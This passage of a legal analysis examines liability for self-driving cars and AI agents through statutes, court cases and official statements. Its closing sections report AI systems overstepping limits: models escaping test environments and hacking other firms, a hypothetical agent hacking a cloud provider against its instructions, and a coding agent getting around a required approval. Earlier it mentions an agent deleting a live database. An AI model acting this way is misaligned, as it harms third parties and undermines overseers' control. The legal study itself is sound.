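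German law reaches a similar result with rules that long predate self-driving cars. Under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act, a vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is strictly liable for the harm it causes on the road, and the victim can claim directly from the keeper's compulsory insurance. A 2017 amendment let drivers of highly automated cars turn their attention from the road, as long as they stay ready to take over, and doubled the caps on the keeper's liability. A 2021 law allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas under a human "technical supervisor", who can work remotely, and required the keeper's insurance to cover that person.

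In Germany, growing autonomy changes what the driver must do and whom the insurer might sue afterwards, but the victim still claims from the same source. German law treats the keeper of a pet in roughly the same way.

### What is in force in late 2026

Most of Britain's scheme is not yet in operation. The authorisation system depends on a statement of safety principles, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. According to *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (Lightwood, 2026), the government plans to put the statement before Parliament in 2027, with the careful and competent human driver as the minimum standard. CMS expects authorisation to begin in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). Until then, nobody can use the immunity, because it applies only to the user-in-charge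 of an authorised vehicle.

Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London's first robotaxi service on 3 September 2026. They used cars licensed as ordinary private hire vehicles rather than the permit scheme for driverless taxis and buses that had opened on 15 May. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) points out that under this licence a human driver stays legally responsible for the whole journey, even while the software is driving. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported that no city in Europe yet had a fully autonomous passenger service.

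UK rules on advertising self-driving vehicles come into force on 7 January 2027. Companies may then use certain words, including "driverless", "autonomous" and "drive itself", only for vehicles the government has approved as self-driving, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). "Autopilot" isn't one of the restricted words, but a separate offence covers any marketing likely to make people think that an unapproved car can safely drive itself.

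### A third of the fault for Tesla

A federal jury in Miami decided *Benavides v. Tesla* in August 2025. Part of the argument was about how Tesla had described Autopilot, a Level 2 system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it, and the car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked SUV that Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and Dillon Angulo were standing beside, killing her and badly injuring him.

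The judge had already dismissed claims that this particular car was faulty and that Tesla had negligently misrepresented it, according to Midpage's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2025). The claims of defective design and inadequate warnings went to trial. The plaintiffs said Tesla should have stopped Autopilot from working on roads it was not designed for, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane.

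The jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee. The victims' losses came to about $129 million, and Tesla's share was $42.6 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that $19.5 million of this share was for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million was for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

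Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to set the verdict aside, and she refused in February 2026. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and its supporters filed briefs in July. The fullest is the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), in which the Chamber and other business groups argue that McGee overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that the missing features were not standard in the industry. They add that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake unnecessarily and cause a collision behind it.

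The point about phantom braking is fair. The argument from industry custom is weaker, since the court in *The T.J. Hooper* held a tugboat owner liable for not having working radios even though most tugs lacked them. Florida does require courts to judge a design by the state of the art when it was made, but General Motors had been selling a system since 2017 that worked only on mapped highways and watched the driver's eyes with a camera.

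The punitive award looks more vulnerable. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that if the court upholds liability, three states' attorneys general want the award cut to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, or about $128 million. The Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending this summer.

Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes an earlier trial in which the jury cleared Tesla over a fatal Autopilot crash. The driver in that case had been drinking. *Benavides* was the first of these cases in which the victim was a third party. Someone standing beside a parked car has not read the manual or clicked through any warnings, so the defense that the driver should have known better is much weaker against their claim.

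The verdict may be overturned, and it is only one jury's view under one state's law. Still, it shows that a maker can owe a large share of the damages even when a human is clearly the driver. The line between Level 2 and Level 3 determines who was driving, but not whether the company gave the driver a reasonably safe system to supervise.

### The safety driver in Tempe

Prosecutors in Arizona treated a similar failure of attention very differently. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car under software control hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator in the driver's seat, was employed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she was looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash.

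The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but it did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When it calculated that a collision was imminent, it held off braking for a second, a delay Uber had built in to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and a few months before the crash it had cut the operators in each car from two to one.

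The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing one. A county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family.

People in Vasquez's position can take the blame for a failure in a system they barely controlled, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, names such people after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Much of the public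 discussion was about the pilots' mistakes, although years of automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at that height.

Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part. She had one job and could have braked, and she was at fault for not watching the road. It is more troubling that the people who removed the second operator and disabled the emergency braking faced no charges. Elish's argument also rests on a few detailed histories, which can show how blame shifts towards the nearest person but not how often this happens.

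The cases also differed in that the criminal prosecutor had to find someone culpable enough to punish, while the civil jury in Miami could divide responsibility by percentage. A system that lets a court assign 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to the maker is less likely to produce a crumple zone than one in which a person is either guilty or not.

The British immunity is partly meant to prevent this by stopping prosecutors from charging a passenger for the software's driving. The transition demand could bring the problem back on a small scale if cars issue it too late or too often. The drivers in London's robotaxis don't have this immunity yet, although they spend whole shifts behind the wheel watching software drive.

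### A five-level scale for AI agents

Several researchers want to apply the British approach to AI agents. *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, a 2024 workshop paper by Smakman, Soder and colleagues, proposed a scale of agent autonomy. Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2025) expanded the paper into a policy brief of the same name for the European think tank Interface. An agent's level on the scale depends on how broad its tasks are, whether the user or the system decides when and how it acts, and how much access it has to outside tools and websites.

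The brief's summary and its main text divide liability in slightly different places.

| Level | Kind of agent | Who is mainly liable, in the summary | Who is mainly liable, in the main text | Strict liability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple, with a few narrow tasks | User | User | Unlikely |
| 2 | Narrow tasks under substantial oversight | User | User | Unlikely |
| 3 | Wider tasks, with the user still in charge | Begins to move to developers | User | Unlikely |
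| 4 | Broad goals, with the user less in control | Begins to move to developers | Moves away from the user | Perhaps, if built-in checks are weak |
| 5 | Open-ended goals and access, with minimal human input | More on developers | Moves away from the user | Possibly |

"Developers" here includes everyone who builds the model or the software around it, and the brief would often hold them jointly responsible so that victims need not work out which one made the mistake. One of its better arguments is that if the law is harder on Level 5 agents, developers have a reason to build Level 3 or 4 agents that stop for approval before spending money.

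The disagreement about Level 3 matters because many agents that ask permission for some steps and not others would fall there. A more basic difficulty is that British law does not really support a sliding scale. Under the 2024 Act, the user has immunity only while an authorised feature is driving, and the transition demand only determines when that immunity ends. Soder and colleagues nevertheless describe the two Acts as using levels of autonomy and transferring liability gradually.

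*Benavides* also poses a problem for the lower end of the scale. McGee's Tesla was at Level 2 of the SAE scale, where the human is plainly in charge, yet the jury still put a third of the fault on the maker. A court that read "user liable" at Level 2 of the agent scale as a reason to ignore the developer would overlook bad monitoring, misleading marketing and a lack of limits on where the system could run.

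### What carries over from cars

A car has one task, and regulators can test it on the same kinds of roads and under the same traffic rules that it will meet in use. A general-purpose agent may draft a contract and then reorganise a database. It may be safe at the first job and dangerous at the second, so a court could learn very little from a single autonomy level or safety test for the whole agent.

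Authorised cars also have a defined operating domain, such as motorways in dry weather. The nearest equivalent for an agent is the set of systems it has permission to use. At PocketOS, a stray token widened that set to include the live database. A car authorised only for motorways can detect that it has left one, but nothing in PocketOS's setup enforced a similar limit on the agent.

The PocketOS case also shows how the scale's criteria can conflict. The task was routine, which suggests a low level, but the agent chose its own method, which suggests a higher one. The token also gave it more access than anyone had intended. Under the brief's main text, PocketOS would remain mainly liable if a court chose Level 3, but liability would shift towards Anysphere and Anthropic if it chose Level 4. Railway, whose deletion rules mattered as much as any other factor, is neither a developer nor a user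 of the agent.

Interface's brief acknowledges a large gap in the comparison with cars, which is that AI agents generally lack prior approval. A British user-in-charge can be free of responsibility for the driving because the government has checked the car and a registered company answers for it. No regulator has checked a typical coding agent in this way, so users have to choose one carefully. The brief warns that shielding users from liability at Level 5 would tempt them to deploy highly autonomous agents carelessly. Its approach would leave some responsibility with both users and developers.

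The temptation is stronger than with cars because a deployer can often raise an agent's autonomy by changing a setting. A driver who tampers with a car to make it drive itself outside its authorised area loses the immunity, whereas a firm that turns off approval requests is usually using the product as sold.

Compulsory insurance could transfer to AI agents more easily, since it doesn't depend on measuring autonomy. But a copy of the 2018 Act would do little for the people whom most agents are likely to harm, such as the car rental customers, whose losses were financial. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to cover financial loss, which thousands of people can suffer when a single database is deleted.

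Handing control back to a human should be easier for AI agents than for cars. A car on a motorway needs someone to respond within seconds, and even stopping can be dangerous. A coding agent that reaches an irreversible command can usually wait a few days for approval. There are exceptions, such as an agent halfway through moving a company's records, but a developer generally has a weaker excuse than a carmaker for a system that carries on when no human responds.

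An agent's autonomy can also change several times in one session. A user might approve each step for an hour and then switch to automatic approval, so a fixed level for the product would be wrong for part of that time. The British rule for cars handles this better than the scale does, because it depends on who was in control when the relevant act took place, even if the consequences come after the handover. If an agent writes a faulty payment script while running alone, and the script fails after the user has resumed checking its work, a court could still trace the loss to the unsupervised period and then ask whether the user should have caught the fault.

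Under the 2024 Act, someone who relies on an authorisation that the government has withdrawn keeps the immunity if they could not reasonably have known about the withdrawal. Deployers may need similar protection from changes they cannot see, such as when a developer updates a model overnight and an agent stops asking for confirmation before it deletes files.

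## What courts have decided about harm done by AI systems

Few lawsuits over AI systems have reached a jury, as *Benavides v. Tesla* did. But judges have ruled on enough trading programs, chatbots and other systems to show that they mostly ask who controlled the system, who was making a statement through it, and whether somebody designed it badly. They have focused on these questions rather than on how much the system understood, which is what they would ask about a child.

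### A trade at 250 times the market price

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered software much simpler than a modern AI agent. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using a program written almost entirely by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. The program needed a price even when nobody else was offering to trade, so Boonen set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one unit of ether, another cryptocurrency. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

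In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the orders on its exchange, so those orders stopped. Quoine's system calculated from the few prices left that two customers might not be able to repay their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was Boonen's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

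Quoine relied on the doctrine of unilateral mistake, which lets a court undo a contract if one side made a fundamental mistake and the other side knew about it. Courts in Singapore can also undo a contract if the other side should have known about the mistake and behaved unconscionably. But no human on either side knew the trades were happening.

Four of the five judges therefore asked whether the programmer, Boonen, knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he was trying to profit from that. He had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, so the defence failed. The majority also thought the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about any term of the trades. Quoine was liable for breach of contract, with damages left for a later hearing, but B2C2 lost a separate claim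 for breach of trust.

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. Such a trader would clearly have seen a malfunction, because B2C2 had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and saw no reason why people who delegate to them should be bound by the results of an obvious malfunction. The majority found it artificial to imagine a human checking the deal when both sides had agreed to trade without human checks.

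The majority could trace the trades back to Boonen because his program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. An agent built on a language model may respond differently to the same input, and nobody writes its responses in advance. The trial judge had expected the law to develop for cases where a computer might be said to "have a mind of its own". Mance's test would be easier to apply to such an agent, since it doesn't depend on a programmer. It would protect a firm whose agent agreed to pay 250 times the market price. It probably wouldn't have helped Heyneman, whose agent bought the Davos sponsorship, unless the organisers had reason to think the purchase was an error.

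The majority's approach does suit AI agents in one respect, because the judges would also consider what people learned after the programming if someone noticed a counterparty's mistake and left the program running to take advantage of it. A company that monitors its agent's deals could easily end up in that position.

### Answering for a chatbot's statements

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to its answer, a passenger who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of buying the ticket, but the answer linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two flights and applied in time, and the airline refused. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation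 and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including fees and interest.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

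Air Canada offered no evidence about what kind of chatbot it used, so the system's sophistication could hardly have affected the decision. The tribunal still found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, without hearing how it was built or tested. Although this was a finding of negligence, it comes close to strict liability for wrong answers. On damages, the airline produced no evidence of the true bereavement fare, so the tribunal assumed that such evidence would not have helped the airline.

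Common-law courts are reluctant to compensate people for purely financial loss, and negligent misrepresentation is one of the main exceptions. It requires a statement on which the victim reasonably relied, so it would not help the hire-car customers in the PocketOS case, who had not relied on anything the agent generated. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts.

A developer won a similar dispute in Georgia, *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation, and in May 2025 the court gave judgment for OpenAI without a trial. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT made mistakes and soon realised that the claim was false, and Walters could not show that OpenAI had been careless or that he had suffered any loss. Users' knowledge that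 ChatGPT made mistakes helped OpenAI, whereas Moffatt had no such reason to doubt an airline's account of its own fares.

People who present a chatbot's output as their own work are also responsible for it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Many courts have since imposed similar penalties.

German courts have treated AI output much like other published statements. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim injunction against xAI after its chatbot, Grok, posted that the campaign group Campact received tax money. The court attributed the claim to xAI. That month, the Frankfurt Regional Court refused an interim order against Google over an AI summary of a medical procedure at the top of its search results. A doctors' association said the summary was wrong and drew readers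 away from its members' websites. The court accepted that a false summary could in principle amount to unlawful obstruction under competition law, but did not think this one was false when read as a whole.

### A chatbot as a defective product

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional personas. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to proceed.

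Most importantly, Conway held that the app was a product as far as the claims concerned defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, and not the ideas the characters expressed. She was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. Google might also be liable as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that it had contributed to the model behind the app.

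This distinction helps because American courts usually treat software as a service. A court can examine an age check or a missing parental control without deciding what kind of thing the chatbot is or what it understood. But the distinction is hard to draw when the alleged defect is the model's tendency to say certain things. A higher court might have clarified it, but in January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death. The parties did not make the terms public.

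Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months. That August, his parents filed *Raine v. OpenAI*, alleging defective design, inadequate warnings and negligence. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said he had broken the terms of use and bypassed safety measures, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. No court had ruled on those arguments at that point.

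The Raines' complaint alleges that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, yet nothing ended the conversations. If that is right, OpenAI had a working detector and did not connect it to anything that would have protected him. The detector's accuracy is evidence against the company because it bears on what OpenAI could have done, whether or not ChatGPT understood the danger.

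Causation is also a difficulty in both cases, because American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an intervening act, with exceptions such as where the defendant had a duty to prevent it. The outcomes may depend more on whether a chatbot company owes a teenage user such a duty than on anything about the model.

### Hiring software as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Mobley sued Workday for discrimination by race, age and disability, and Workday argued that the discrimination statutes did not cover software vendors.

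In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California let the main claims proceed. The federal statutes at issue define an employer to include "any agent" of the employer. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers had handed it a traditional part of an employer's job, deciding which applicants to reject and which to consider further. Under this theory, the agent is the company Workday, and the program is only the tool it uses to do the work.

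Lin saw no legal difference between delegating that job to people and delegating it to software. She discussed an earlier case in which an outside administrator had calculated pensions in a way that favoured men. If Workday were right, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that made the same calculations.

At the hearing, Lin also asked about a hypothetical vendor whose tool rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, without employers knowing. Workday's lawyer accepted that those employers could not be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that nobody would be liable unless the vendor was liable as an agent.

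The software's sophistication had some effect on this ruling. Lin noted that the tools allegedly did more than apply the employers' criteria "in a rote way", because they took part in the decision. An employer would probably have been solely responsible if the software had only followed its instructions to remove applicants without a driving licence. Of the rulings, this is the clearest example of how liability can extend to a software supplier as the software makes more of the decisions. But the supplier's liability arises from what the employers delegated, and the employers can remain liable too.

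In her order, Lin allowed the claims to go ahead but rejected a separate theory that Workday was an employment agency, because the company did not find candidates for employers. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. She did not find in either order that the software had discriminated against anybody.

### An agent that shops

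These cases involved software that traded by fixed rules, answered questions or sorted applications. The first important appeal about an AI agent in the modern sense concerned Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon through the customer's account. It sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

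In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI agents off Amazon's website, but Perplexity chose not to make them identify themselves, which would have let Amazon block them. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop this access while the case continued. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains the judge's view that an agent's access may be illegal if the website's owner forbids it, even when the customer has given permission.

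The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted that order in August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). The federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They considered the assistant, "however advanced", a tool, so they asked which person had used it to enter Amazon's computers. They concluded that the customer had, because only the customer's browser communicated directly with Amazon's servers.

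Amazon argued that the assistant went beyond an ordinary browser because it acted by itself, and that its actions were Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers directed it. Perplexity compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address. The judges thought neither side's precedents fitted well, but they did not accept that more autonomy made Perplexity the one entering the site. They were also cautious because the law is mainly criminal, and on Amazon's reading ordinary shoppers might have committed a crime by helping Perplexity enter the site.

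Treating the customer as the actor makes sense when the agent does what the customer asked, but less so when it does something nobody wanted. If a customer asks for toothpaste and the agent breaks into another shopper's account, it would be strange to say that the customer entered that account on purpose. The law requires intent, so possibly no one would have violated it in that case.

The judges said they were not deciding whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the assistant does, and that evidence of greater control by Perplexity might change the result. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports a trade association's complaint that the ruling created "profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its agent. The association also thought the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control.

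The August ruling sent the lawsuit back to the district court, where Amazon could try to produce better evidence of control. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the appeal, according to Yona, a legal writer at FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September and left the ruling in place.

### Whether the system's sophistication mattered

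| Case | Who was liable, or may be | What the decision depended on | Did sophistication matter? | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Quoine* | The exchange | The contract and the programmer's knowledge | Yes, because the program was deterministic | Final on liability |
| *Moffatt* | The airline | A misleading statement on its website | No | Final small-claims decision |
| *Walters* | Nobody | Whether the reader believed the output, and proof of fault and loss | Only in that users knew of its errors | Judgment without trial |
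| *Garcia* | Character Technologies, and perhaps Google | Alleged defects in the app | No | Settled after an early order |
| *Mobley* | Workday | The job that employers had delegated | Somewhat, because the software allegedly helped to decide | Early orders |
| *Amazon* | Not Perplexity, under the hacking laws | Who entered Amazon's computers | No, on the evidence so far | Interim order lifted |

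None of these courts asked whether the system had the understanding and self-control that would make a person responsible. The system's workings mattered only in *Quoine* and *Mobley*, where they helped the judges decide which human's knowledge counted or what job a company had taken on. This fits the idea that courts look at control, representation and defect, though *Quoine* also depended on what a programmer was thinking when he wrote his program.

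The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because judges mostly answer the arguments that lawyers make. A claimant gains nothing by proving that a chatbot was responsible, since it cannot pay. Defendants have more to gain from that argument, but Air Canada, which came closest to making it, neither explained it nor offered evidence. A well-funded defendant with expert witnesses could argue it more seriously, but no court has yet had to rule on such a case.

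Only *Quoine*, *Moffatt* and *Walters* ended in a judgment on liability, and *Moffatt* involved less than a thousand dollars. In *Garcia* and *Mobley* the judges had to assume the claimants' allegations were true, so their orders show which legal theories are possible, not which ones succeed. Settlements also skew the record, because a company has the strongest reason to settle when it expects to lose. The cases that could have produced the clearest rulings against developers may therefore end in private.

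Court cases about AI agents that act are also rare. Shortly before the Ninth Circuit ruled, the law firm Baker McKenzie found few American decisions that explicitly mentioned such agents. None of the rulings discussed here deals with the situation that IMDA's working group of Singapore lawyers found especially difficult, in which everyone takes sensible precautions and the agent still does something harmful that nobody expected. Most of the group thought contract and negligence law could handle many other cases, perhaps with some adaptation. But they expected claimants to struggle with the cost of finding out what had happened inside a complicated system, which may be one reason so few cases exist.

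### Models that broke out of tests

Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, describes a series of incidents in the summer of 2026. While OpenAI and Anthropic were testing models, some of the models, without being told to, escaped their test environments, reached the open internet and broke into other organisations' systems, including Hugging Face's.

They are simpler than the PocketOS deletion in one respect, because no deployer or outside user stood between the developer and the victim. The developer had trained the model, which was running because of the developer's own test. The developer could not blame a customer for leaving a token in a file or ignoring a warning, though it might blame the victim for weak security or a contractor for a badly built test environment.

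Even so, a victim would not have an easy claim. If a court followed the Ninth Circuit and looked for the person using the tool, it would find the developer. But the hacking law requires intentional access, and the staff running a test presumably did not intend the model to attack a stranger. Negligence looks more promising, since a company that tests whether a model can hack has good reason to foresee what it might do if it escaped the test environment. However, if the victim lost mainly staff time and investigators' fees, the usual obstacle to claims for purely financial loss would apply.

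The rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*, a case about a burst reservoir, covers dangerous things that escape from land. IMDA includes it among the existing rules that might apply to AI agents, and a developer that keeps a model with hacking skills in a closed environment is in some ways like a landowner who stores a large amount of water. But a court would have to stretch the rule considerably to cover software that leaves a test environment through a network connection.

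No lawsuit or official penalty over these incidents seems to have become public. The organisations may have settled privately, or decided that their losses were too small to justify suing a large AI company. An organisation that did sue would rely heavily on the developer's records of the test, because the organisation's logs would show the break-in but not how the model got out.

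## Statutes and official statements on autonomous AI

Because courts have ruled on so few cases, officials and lawmakers have begun to set out how liability for autonomous AI should work before the lawsuits arrive. Nearly all of them refuse to let a company blame its software, but they differ a good deal on how to treat a victim who cannot show that anybody was careless.

### Britain's comparison with a child

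In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement on accidental harm from AI under the private law of England and Wales. The taskforce is a government-backed group of lawyers and academics that explains how existing law probably applies to new technology. Its statements do not bind judges but carry some weight. Its chairman, Sir Geoffrey Vos, was one of the judges who held Vince's estate liable for his nephew's burns.

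The taskforce had to consider whether an AI system's own act could be an intervening act, which would end the liability of the people who built or deployed it. A deliberate act by an adult often has that effect. Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* that the taskforce instead compared autonomous AI with a child. Because children have limited autonomy, the first wrongdoer usually remains liable after a child's act, even if the child acted deliberately.

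In the English case *Haynes v Harwood* (1935), a driver left a horse-drawn van unattended in a busy London street. A boy threw a stone at the horses and they bolted, injuring a policeman who stopped them. The van's owner had to pay even though the boy acted deliberately, because mischief by children was one of the dangers of leaving horses there.

This comparison is about keeping the adults liable, not about excusing an AI system as the law excuses a four-year-old. But taken literally, it would have the awkward result of releasing developers from liability once their models were capable enough, because a court is more likely to treat a 17-year-old's deliberate act as an intervening act than a five-year-old's.

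The taskforce had another reason, which does not weaken in this way. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce accepted that an AI system's autonomous acts are close in substance to human decisions, but noted that there may be nobody else the law can hold responsible. By contrast, someone harmed by a 17-year-old can sue the 17-year-old. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) had made a similar point about the draft, warning of a "justice gap" if an AI system's behaviour broke the chain of causation.

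The taskforce concluded that a developer, a deployer or both are "highly likely" to be liable for harm that AI causes autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Liability depends largely on the system's capabilities and limitations, its level of autonomy, and the supervision that people exercised or should have exercised. The system's capabilities are evidence of what people could expect, not of fault in the system itself. For example, a developer that knows its model can find and use exposed passwords has more reason to foresee a break-in. A deployer cannot reduce its liability by switching off supervision that it should have kept.

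Law firms have read the statement differently. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* takes it to mean that developers are more likely to be liable the more a system can do without people. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the taskforce also thought courts might find it hard to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless tort law develops.

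The two readings are compatible, because the "highly likely" conclusion is about causation, and a victim must also prove a duty of care and a failure to take care. The taskforce thought the maker of a narrow tool, such as one that reads medical scans, might owe patients a duty if the maker should have known that the tool made dangerous errors that radiologists would struggle to spot. It thought the developer of a general-purpose model was unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. Greater autonomy could therefore make it easier for a victim to prove causation but harder to prove a duty of care.

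The taskforce was also more lenient about misuse. A knife manufacturer is not normally liable for a stabbing, and the taskforce compared it to a developer whose model helps a criminal. The developer would be liable only in certain cases, such as when the model was obviously dangerous or the developer failed to prevent misuse it should have stopped. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison, because a misused model could do far more damage than a knife.

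### Why English law has no vicarious liability for AI

The taskforce rejected the comparison between AI systems and employees that Lior and Diamantis favour. As Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains, vicarious liability requires a wrong by another legal person, and an AI system is not a legal person. A company can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

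This objection is about legal form and does not answer Diamantis's worry that firms could escape liability by automating. The final statement reduces that worry in one area by adding a discussion of non-delegable duties, which stay with an organisation even if it gives the work to somebody else. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by outside contractors. The Supreme Court held that the council's duty covered the contractors' carelessness, although the council had not been careless itself.

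The taskforce's example is a National Health Service (NHS) trust that uses a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, even if it took every reasonable step to keep patients safe. The trust can then ask the developer to contribute. For the patient, the result is much like vicarious liability, and it doesn't depend on how autonomous the tool is.

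This is less useful for AI agents in general, for two reasons. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) point out in *New tech old law part 2* that these duties are rare and arise in places such as schools, prisons and care homes. PocketOS owed no such duty to people collecting hire cars. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin also summarise the *Woodland* rule as covering harm from the contractor's negligence, so it is less clear that the patient would win if the developer had been careful too and the tool still missed a tumour.

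The taskforce was fairly optimistic about problems of proof. If an application developer should have recorded what went into its system and did not, a court may interpret the victim's evidence generously and the developer's critically. A court may also relax the usual rule that defendants are liable only for harm that would not have happened without their carelessness. Suppose three firms' careless agents each send a server 50 requests a second, and it crashes at 90. Any two agents would have been enough to crash it, so each firm could say that the crash would have happened without its agent. English law can hold all three firms liable because each materially contributed to the crash.

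Strict liability is narrow in Britain. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally applies to AI only when it is part of a physical product, such as a car. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is reviewing whether the Act should cover software. For now, people harmed by an AI agent usually bear the loss themselves if nobody was at fault and they have no contract to rely on.

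### Alice's agent

The Singapore paper tests this problem on an invented case. Company Y sells a personal assistant that operates a computer as a person would, by clicking and typing. Y's terms warn that the agent may do unexpected things and that users are responsible for them. Alice gives the agent access to a document that she stores with a cloud provider, Z, and that contains her phone number and credit card details. In each new task, she tells the agent to ask before doing anything sensitive or high-impact.

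Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent can't open the document. It hacks Z's servers to get the details, which prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' files. Some of those customers later lose money to identity theft. The agent wrote in its recorded reasoning that the hack is a high-impact action and that it would normally consult Alice, but that she is asleep and the class may fill up.

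This is plausible. A member of the group described a coding agent that had fixed a bug but needed approval from the company's head of engineering to release the fix. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way around the approval requirement and released it.

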